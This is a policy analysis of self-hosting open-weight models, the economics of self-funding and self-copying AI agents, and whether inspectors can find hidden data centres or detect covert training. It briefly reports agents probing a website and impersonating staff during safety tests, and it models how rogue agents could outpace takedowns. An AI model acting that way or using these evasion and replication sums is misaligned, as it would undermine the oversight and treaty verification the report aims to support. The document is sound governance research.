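K3 needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, or eight AMD MI350X or MI355X chips, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide for vLLM, a program that runs AI models. Eight MI355X chips have about 2,470 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 900 for the text the model is working on after the model is loaded. Spheron notes that a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips cannot load the model. The smallest H100 set-up it describes has 32 chips in four servers.

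AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI, so eight of the newest probably cost several hundred thousand dollars. A fuller estimate is possible for the older H100s. The table uses Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. It assumes that the chips last four years, that the whole installation draws twice as much power as its chips, and that electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

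| 32 H100s | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase | About $1 million, or $21,000 a month over four years |
| Power | 22 kilowatts for the chips, about 45 in all |
| Electricity | About $3,200 a month |
| Rent, if the user does not buy | $23,000 a month for every dollar of hourly rent per chip |

An owner would thus pay about $24,000 a month, before staff and premises. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million that it writes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting only the tokens written, the owner would have to produce 2.4 billion a month, or more than 900 a second, before the cluster became cheaper than buying from Moonshot. A large company might produce that many, but a small group would be paying mainly for independence from a provider.

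The installation would draw about as much power as 35 American homes, a thousandth of what the 33,000-chip training cluster needs. It would still exceed 16 H100-equivalents, the limit above which Scher and colleagues want owners to register. The eight AMD chips would probably exceed it too. AMD lists each chip at 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and if 8-bit arithmetic runs at half that speed, the eight count as about 20 H100s.

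### One gaming chip and a lot of ordinary memory

A rule that counts arithmetic operations can miss a computer that relies on a large memory instead. In December 2026 the company Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with 748 billion parameters, on a computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a chip made for video games. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) reports a speed of about 79 tokens a second with the parameters exactly as DeepSeek released them. The chip has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so most of the parameters were stored in the computer's ordinary memory. The program used 468 gibibytes (about 500 gigabytes) of that memory.

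The company was demonstrating its own software, with one request and the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. The computer also had a server processor and far more memory than a home PC. But a rule about AI chips would probably not cover this computer.

The design of the model helped. About 196 billion of its parameters form a lookup table for short sequences of tokens. The program needs only a few rows of the table at a time, so the table can stay on an ordinary disk, according to Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to running the model at home. Unsloth, which makes software for this purpose, also offers compressed versions:

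| Number format | Memory needed, with the table on disk |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 315 GB |
| 4-bit | 305 GB |
| 3-bit | 256–290 GB |
| 2-bit | 176–205 GB |
| 1-bit | 128–145 GB |

The 8-bit version is hardly bigger than the 4-bit one because DeepSeek's own release already stores much of the model in 4 bits. The smallest versions fit on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. One of the 1-bit versions has the same most likely next token as the original 88 per cent of the time. A long task takes many thousands of tokens, so the other 12 per cent would amount to a large number of differences, though the figure does not measure how many of them are harmless.

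Running the model this way is not especially cheap. At 79 tokens a second, the Axel Labs machine would generate 6.8 million tokens in a day. DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million tokens outside peak hours, as Franzen reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026), so buying that output would cost about $4. If the machine drew 1 kilowatt, a day's electricity alone would cost $2.40.

### How many months behind

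The value of independence depends on what the available models can do. Epoch AI has measured in several ways how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer.

| Comparison | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months | January–May 2026 |
| Spatial reasoning, tested on furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
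| Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that fit on one gaming chip | 6–12 months | August 2025 |

Epoch AI calculated the four-month lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag rose to six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the older leader. The average score gap was similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

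The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and because the leading companies do not always release their best models. Refusals can also distort comparisons. In Moonshot's in-house coding test, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused or handed over to a fallback on 14 of 80 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. These models' safeguards may therefore make K3 look closer to them in capability than it is.

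K3.1 Pro came even closer. In October, the comparison site Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of the other leading models, Willison reported. By mid-November, two newer closed models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped Epoch AI's separate index. The gap widens and narrows with each release, so an average over several months is a better guide than any single ranking.

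The figure for cyber capabilities matters most to governments, and a second source supports it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months. A model half a year behind can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A user who runs such a model at home can also remove its safeguards, and no provider sees the requests.

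The estimate for gaming chips is more than a year old and referred to a chip that cost under $2,500. Epoch AI warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so their lag in real use may be longer. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that any frontier ability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This holds only while somebody keeps releasing strong models. If the Chinese companies stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month until somebody else caught up.

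### What independence does not include

Self-hosting gives a state, company or individual privacy and protection from being cut off, and it also lets them adapt the model. For instance, Singapore's SEA-LION V4 builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen to serve the languages of South-East Asia, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily. Even a state that cannot buy American chips could use Huawei hardware, since the company has announced that K3.1 Pro can run on two of its systems.

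Serving a whole country would require much more computing capacity. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use, according to the hosting company Northflank. After K3 launched in July 2026, demand exceeded Moonshot's own capacity so quickly that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). A ministry with 32 H100s could give some of its staff a private assistant, but to serve every school and hospital as well, it would have to ration use or buy far more chips.

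The owner of a model also cannot train the next one. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an earlier and much smaller model from Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At the 40 per cent of top speed assumed earlier, 32 H100s perform about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP a month, so training K2.5 on them would take 15 years. If better algorithms cut the computation required to a third each year, the same cluster could train a model as good as K2.5 in about seven months by the end of 2029, but the leading models would be far ahead by then. Owners who run a model themselves are therefore free from the developer's decisions about that model, but they still depend on someone else to train its successor.

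### When an AI system could pay its own way

A self-sovereign agent, which keeps itself running without continuing human help, faces the same hardware costs and has to earn the money to cover them. Qu and colleagues state the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a day or a week. Its costs over the same period are inference, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. An agent that breaks even on average can still go bankrupt after a bad week, so it also needs a reserve.

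One of their examples gives a rough idea of revenue. An AI agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. If such an agent reads 20 million tokens a day and writes 2 million, inference costs $60 at K3.1 Pro's prices. If failed attempts add 50% to that, and tools, servers and fees cost another $5, the total is $95 a day, more than three times the revenue.

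The table shows the agent's daily profit or loss if inference becomes ten times cheaper each year while the $5 stays the same. A tenfold yearly fall is the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for a fixed level of performance.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total daily cost | $95 | $14 | $5.90 |
| Balance if earnings stay at $29 | −$66 | +$15 | +$23.10 |
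| Balance if earnings halve each year | −$66 | +$0.50 | +$1.35 |
| Balance if earnings fall tenfold each year | −$66 | −$11.10 | −$5.61 |

If its earnings stay fixed, the agent becomes profitable within a year. Even if inference became only five times cheaper, it would still make a profit of $6 a day. But competition may lower what customers pay for the work. Cheaper inference helps the agent only if its pay falls more slowly than the cost of inference. If both fall at the same rate, the agent never breaks even, because its other costs do not fall.

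The choice of model affects cost as much as a year of progress does. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the same number of tokens costs $4.20 instead of $60, which brings the total to about $11 a day. An agent that could earn $29 a day with this cheaper model would already be profitable. How much an agent could earn is therefore more uncertain than how much its inference would cost.

These sums assume that the agent buys its tokens from a company that could close its account. A cluster of its own would remove that risk, but 32 H100s cost about $800 a day even for an owner. It would take 28 copies of the agent, each contributing $29 a day, to pay for the cluster, and whoever hosted the cluster could switch off all the copies at once.

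### How profit limits copying

Qu and colleagues' condition for a family of copies to persist is that new copies start faster than hosts remove existing ones (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). An agent that pays for its computing from its earnings has to save up for each new copy, so its income limits how fast it can start them.

Let *s* be a copy's daily surplus, *K* the cost of setting up another one, and *T* the average number of days before a host removes a copy. A copy can then pay for a new one every *K* ÷ *s* days, so λ_spawn is at most *s* ÷ *K*, while λ_takedown is 1 ÷ *T*. The family can persist only if

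*s* × *T* > *K*

For an agent to keep spreading, each copy must on average earn a larger surplus over its lifetime than it costs to start another. If starting a copy costs $300, including a reserve, an agent with a surplus of $15 a day needs to survive for more than 20 days on average. With a surplus of 50 cents a day, it needs more than 600 days. Competition that reduces the agent's profit can therefore stop it from spreading even if it remains profitable.

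The developer's share has the same effect. Qu and colleagues expect early agents to pay into a wallet that the developer shares, or hand over part of their surplus as a kind of tax. If the developer takes half, the copies have to last twice as long. A developer who wanted the family to spread as fast as possible would take nothing, but would have no income from it. None of this applies to an agent that runs on stolen computing power, because somebody else pays its costs.

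### What agents have shown they can do

The agent earned real money from its blog posts, but one good week is little evidence of how long the income would last. Each post earned about 10 cents, so the agent needed a platform that was willing to publish thousands of them.

Benchmarks of paid work cover a wider range of tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects from the online marketplace Upwork, including 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite it and another benchmark as evidence that agents can cover their running costs on a range of tasks. This is much weaker than evidence of a viable business, because an agent that makes money on a few projects can lose it on the many that clients would reject. A real freelancer also has to find customers, win their trust, pass the marketplace's identity checks and get paid.

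Failure rates on other tests suggest that rejected work could be expensive. On Agents' Last Exam, a public test of AI agents, K3 passed 28 per cent of the tasks and the best closed model in Moonshot's comparison passed about 30 per cent. If each attempt had a 28 per cent chance of success, the agent would need about 3.5 attempts for every success. In the example above, the total cost after one year would be $26 a day instead of $14, leaving a profit of only $3. Blog posts are presumably easier than these tasks, but they pay very little.

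The trial in which none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee supports the same conclusion. However, it used a research organisation's own work, and a customer who wants a cheap logo may be less demanding.

The evidence on replication is harder to interpret because "copying itself" can mean two things. An agent that buys its tokens needs to copy only its own software, memory and keys, which are small. A fully independent agent also has to copy the model, which may be far beyond an agent that can do the first kind of copying. K3's files would take about three and a half hours to transfer at a gigabit per second, and every copy would need at least eight of the newest chips or a slower substitute, such as the Axel Labs machine.

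Qu and colleagues base their argument mainly on the individual steps. Software can already set up rented servers and install programs on them, and some sellers of inference and computing power accept cryptocurrency. This makes each step plausible, but it does not show how often an agent would complete the whole sequence or how soon a host would notice.

Identity checks are one of the obstacles, and AI agents have tried to pass as people. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, during another organisation's safety tests, agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. They did not obtain any private data. Keeping up a false identity with a cloud company is also much harder than briefly trying to deceive one organisation, because the company sends a bill every month and can ask for documents at any time.

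## Whether an undeclared data centre can be found

An undeclared data centre is visible from outside only if it is large enough. *How to Catch a GPU*, in which Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compare eight treaty proposals, puts the minimum at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided that nobody has deliberately hidden the site. A cluster of 33,000 H100s, which is above that size, uses as much electricity as a small town. The 32 H100s that can run one of the best open-weight models are far below it and use about as much as 35 homes.

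### Why hidden chips are the hardest to control

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement. Inspectors then have three tasks:

- stop the chips they know about from doing forbidden work;
- make sure that every new chip goes to a site they know about;
- find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Controlling known chips gets more expensive as a dangerous model needs fewer of them, because more owners have enough chips for such a model. Control is still possible, because inspectors check each chip and can cut the power to the whole site if the checks leave doubt.

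Tracking new chips is also still feasible, because few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In the worst case, governments could halt production. A secret chip factory might become feasible once simpler chips were good enough to train a dangerous model, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

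Finding undeclared chips, by contrast, gets harder each time the threshold falls. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more of those to rule out. This task also gets the least attention in the treaty proposals. Six of the eight would use satellites and five would protect whistleblowers, but two contain no measure for finding hidden sites.

If governments did control all new chips, they would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. A hidden stock could not grow, and its chips would gradually fail, but better algorithms would more than make up for these failures. If each year a hidden cluster lost a fifth of its chips and the compute needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds, the cluster could train that model 2.4 times as fast as the year before.

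### What an observer loses at each size

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment makes it look different from other buildings when seen from above. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates with the price of about $31,000 per H100 implied by Scher and colleagues.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Places with a similar load | Price of the chips |
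|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Large cooling plant | Some cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry | $3.1 billion |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus mines and factories | $310 million |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals and hotels | $31 million |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses in the United States alone | $3.1 million |

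A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious.

A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a supermarket or a mid-size office, so its cooling equipment no longer gives it away. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container, with cooling units like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the exterior, and a country can close its airspace.

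Electricity records can help inspectors find a data centre because its load is nearly flat, while most businesses use much less power at night. However, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have nearly flat loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. Inspectors can therefore use flat loads of 10 megawatts to list places to visit, but not to determine which one trains AI. At 1 megawatt the list includes large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and at 100 kilowatts it is too long to be useful. The records also belong to utility companies, so foreign inspectors need the host country's help to see them.

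Satellite images and electricity records are more useful together than separately, since a site that looks like a warehouse from above may use far too much power for one. Koopmanschap and Barten are much less hopeful about intercepting network traffic, because the chips in a training run exchange their results inside the building. Sensors for vibration or noise must be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are no use for a wide search.

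Sales records and human sources become less useful more gradually. Few organisations can spend $3.1 billion on chips without attracting notice, but spending $3.1 million is an ordinary equipment purchase. A smaller site also employs fewer people who might talk about it.

Running a finished model already takes a smaller installation than any listed in the table. None of the physical detection methods discussed here would find the 32 H100s that run Kimi K3, let alone eight newer chips.

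### The single test behind the 10-megawatt limit

The best evidence on satellite detection comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre in his sample with more than 10 megawatts of capacity and missed every smaller one, though there were only four of these (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

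Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also argue that cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, which is an independent reason to expect a limit of about this size.

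Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. If inspectors ran a classifier over 100,000 large buildings and it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, they would have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate alongside a handful of real sites. Epoch AI avoids this problem by studying images of sites it knows about, so its map of large data centres depends on somebody mentioning them. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some sites are too obscure to turn up in news, rumours or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Clymer's classifier worked at 10 megawatts, a tenth of that size.

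Deliberate hiding makes an undeclared data centre harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger one difficult to conceal.

### How quickly a training cluster shrinks below the limit

A run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would need about 16,000 H100 chips if it lasted 180 days, since each chip working at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. At Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, they would draw about 16 megawatts, which is above the minimum for satellite detection.

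If the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until *N* chips are enough is

*t* = ln(16,000 ÷ *N*) ÷ ln(*r*)

With threefold progress a year, the run needs fewer than 10,000 chips after about five months, fewer than 1,000 after 2.5 years and fewer than 100 after 4.6 years.

Chips also do about a third more work per watt each year. If that continues, the power a run needs falls by a factor of 1.33 × *r* a year, which is about fourfold when *r* is three. The next table shows how many months it takes for the run to pass each limit.

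| Yearly fall in compute needed | Under 1,000 H100-equivalents | Under 1 megawatt | Under 100 H100-equivalents | Under 100 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 | 24 | 55 | 44 |
| 10-fold | 14 | 13 | 26 | 24 |
| 60-fold | 8 | 8 | 15 | 14 |

The efficiency gain from new chips matters most when algorithms improve slowly. It brings the 100-kilowatt mark forward by almost a year at threefold progress, but by only about a month at 60-fold. Someone who cannot buy new chips does not get this gain, so controls on new chips also help to preserve the heat and power signals of old ones.

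The 60-fold row is the least certain, because that rate is for catching up with existing models. But even in the slowest row, the number of chips needed for the run falls below 100 before the self-measuring chips that Ansari discusses are likely to be widespread.

All these figures are for a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP. A developer who wanted to match the leaders of 2029 in secret would need a far larger site.

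### Counting chips when buildings are hard to find

Inspectors could also start from the number of chips sold and work out where they went. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources can trace 15.7 million (78 per cent) of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI had located the sites of just 15 per cent, partly because it looked only for very large sites. The paper calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly 25 per cent of the world total, which implies a similar total of about 20 million.

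Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million elsewhere. Many are probably not hidden. Epoch AI thinks the most important owners after the five giants are smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, of which there are dozens. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster, though a very loose one. A million H100-equivalents would make a site as big as Stargate Abilene, or about 60 clusters of the size in the example.

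Counting is especially hard in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two teams that independently arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 4 per cent of that total, far too small to show up as a discrepancy.

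### Smuggling as a test of sales records

Sales records can miss large numbers of chips when buyers and sellers want to evade detection, as smuggling into China despite American export controls shows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

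The estimate combines two approaches. One adds up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by how much each sells, and gives 700,000. The publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000 chips, most of them from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, about 50,000 chips are apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

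The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. No direct measurement exists, so the true amount of smuggling could be far from the central estimate.

Governments and companies do find diverted chips, but often late. Nvidia's count of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres revealed a discrepancy. In another case, a Chinese appliance maker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. Smugglers who are caught usually leave records of earlier shipments, from which investigators can learn a great deal.

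Chips that disappear from sales records may still appear in public documents. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that Bloomberg found restricted chips listed in permit documents for planned data centres. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the buyers, who were evading American law, had no reason to hide them from their own government. If China had signed a treaty, a secret project would have to keep its chips out of local permits too.

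An undeclared data centre might also have the state's help. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group under its chief to help companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. If that is right, figures for private smuggling may understate what a determined government could obtain.

### Data centres under the sea

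Some writers on treaties worry that a state could hide a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether such a site could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents. Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The installation drew 240 kilowatts, while a leading AI cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts.

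Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At that rate, the 180-day run in the example, which uses almost the same number of chips, would stop about 1,400 times. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, for example by replugging a connector or cleaning an optical fibre. A state could install a great deal of spare equipment instead, but this would make the project slow and very expensive.

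A finished underwater data centre would be difficult to spot. In most coastal waters, its heat would disperse before it measurably warmed the surface. Its electrical equipment would hum, but underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, which usually means inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so inspectors would probably need a sonar survey to identify the source.

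Construction is much easier to watch. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, which is the closest existing skill to making the pressure vessels. Satellites can monitor the ships and shipyards, and repeated maintenance visits would provide further chances to detect the site. These methods would not help if a state finished the site before monitoring began.

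Teague and colleagues conclude that a hidden data centre is unlikely to be built at sea because one on land would be easier to build and run. This seems right for a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Much smaller clusters may be enough in a few years, and hiding one would not require such elaborate measures.

### How much computing power a state might hide

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how large a hidden site could be. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also estimated how much computing a whole country could hide and assessed whether it would matter. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China move almost all AI chips into sites that both countries can inspect, and put off superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this strategy Plan A.

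*Additional research for Plan A* assumes that China cheats as competently as it can. It estimates that a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project later.

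Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the hidden share at 1.5 per cent in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). That is just above the top of the quoted range and makes more sense as a bad case than as a central estimate.

The range may be optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had already moved about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute into China by the end of 2025, twice the supplement's upper figure. However, those smugglers faced neither the competent execution of American policy that the supplement assumes nor the inspectors that both countries would have in chip factories under Plan A. How much a state could hide therefore depends heavily on how good the controls are in the year or two before a deal, when it would have the strongest reason to stockpile.

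Even 200,000 H100-equivalents is more than twelve times the cluster in the example, so a hidden project could easily match today's leading models. Plan A tolerates this because the declared sites would have at least 70 times as much computing power. Alexander reports an estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A passage quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog gives such a project a less than 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win.

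Plan A lets declared compute grow but restricts research on algorithms to keep the hidden project behind, because new algorithms can leak to a secret site and chips cannot. Barnett and his co-authors at MIRI would also restrict research but would keep compute low. The forecaster Tom Davidson objects that Plan A would build up a huge stock of chips that either country could turn to dangerous research if the deal broke down. Others in the discussion would slow AI mainly by limiting compute, partly because such limits are easier to enforce.

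The scenario's critics also ask what happens if someone discovers a method that needs only modest hardware. One commenter replies that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for the years up to 2023. That makes a sudden breakthrough on a few chips less likely, but still possible. Alexander writes that deals between countries that do not trust each other become impossible once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model. He thinks such a deal could last a few decades at most, because chips and algorithms are slowly improving.

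The 10 per cent estimate applies only to a secret project meant to win a race. As one reader of the blog points out, China might gain simply because the deal slows America down, whatever happens to the hidden project. A group could also train a model able to cause a catastrophe without being ahead of anyone, and hiding even a tenth of a per cent of the world's chips would be enough for that.

### What would make an undeclared site easier to find

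Modelling suggests that a developer could spread one training run over many small sites at some extra cost. Searching for large buildings would then be much less effective, so most countermeasures focus on the chips, the money and the people involved.

One option is to tighten the rules on who must register. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100-equivalents, a measure of processing speed. A machine that takes part in training a large model also needs a lot of fast memory, even if its processors are slow. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so a rule could require registration above either that speed or that amount of memory, which would cover some owners whom a limit on speed alone would miss. If the rule counted ordinary computer memory as well, it would catch machines like the one Axel Labs used, but also many business servers unrelated to AI. Lowering either limit would also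 bring in more harmless owners for inspectors to deal with.

A registration rule relies on owners to come forward, so it works best alongside records that the owners do not control. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to the building where it is installed. American authorities already do something similar on a small scale. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* describes trackers in some deliveries of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, and adds that resellers in China look for them. A tracker in the packaging can reveal a smuggling route, but not where the chip is a year later. To establish that, the chip would have to report its own location, as Barnett proposes, or someone would have to visit. Tracking also does little to locate chips sold before it starts, which is a reason to start early.

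Trade and company records can help trace those older chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used such records to map how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. It traced purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia and the owners of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. Financial investigators have a good chance of noticing a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s because it would cost $310 million. A 100-chip cluster costs about as much as a hospital scanner, so to notice one, banks would have to check what was bought as well as the amount, and sellers would have to describe the equipment honestly.

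Whistleblowers may be the best hope of exposing a large project run by a state. If each person who knows about it independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 99 per cent for 500 people, about 40 per cent for 50 and 5 per cent for 5. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, and probably too high for a government that chooses loyal staff and punishes those who talk. Rewards and safe asylum could raise it, but a project that needs only a handful of people would still be hard to expose this way.

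Inspectors also need a way to follow up a tip. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which one country can demand to see a suspicious site in another. If a country refuses, its rivals have to rely on their own intelligence agencies. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that these agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other country's cooperation.

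All these methods are more likely to succeed against a longer project. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden project in any given year, a ten-year project has an 11 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout, while a six-month training run has an 89 per cent chance.

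## Whether monitoring can show what known chips are doing

Smaller hidden sites are harder to find, but inspectors who know where a chip is can take readings from it whatever the size of the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the think tank RAND, divides the inspectors' task into confirming that the work an operator declares took place as described and confirming that the chips did nothing else. An operator might truthfully report running a chatbot service on half of its machines for a month, but leave out a training run on the other half.

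### How training differs from inference

A model produces text by running forward passes, in which data moves through it in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and the backward pass about 4. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text, and roughly three times the energy.

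*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical limit on how well an operator can disguise training. The operator can spread the extra energy use over a longer period or train less, but cannot avoid it. But the ratio is useful on its own only if inspectors know how much text the chips processed.

Training also uses more memory than running a finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Training it in a common set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, because the chips also hold a correction for each parameter, running averages of past corrections and a more precise copy of the model. Training chips also exchange their corrections after every step, in regular bursts of network traffic that separate copies of a finished model do not produce.

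A single measurement can still make other work look like training. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic an H100 did for each byte it moved from memory in 286 difficult cases that were not training. In 101 of them, the result fell within the range typical of training. Reading a long prompt, for example, looks almost the same as training on this measure. A reliable test therefore has to monitor the chip over time.

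### Nine readings a second apart

Rahman and Tajdari built such a test from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. Their software took the readings once a second and had no access to the model, the training data or the program.

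The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models from four generations, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. The software split the readings into short windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, trends and repeating patterns. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, then classified each window as training or not.

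In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on undisguised work, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time with 30-second windows. It identified 98.9 per cent of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of other workloads. Five-second windows worked almost as well. The researchers also left each of nine chip models out of the classifier's training data in turn and tested it on the missing model, still using undisguised work. It made no mistakes on eight of them and was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on the ninth, the B200.

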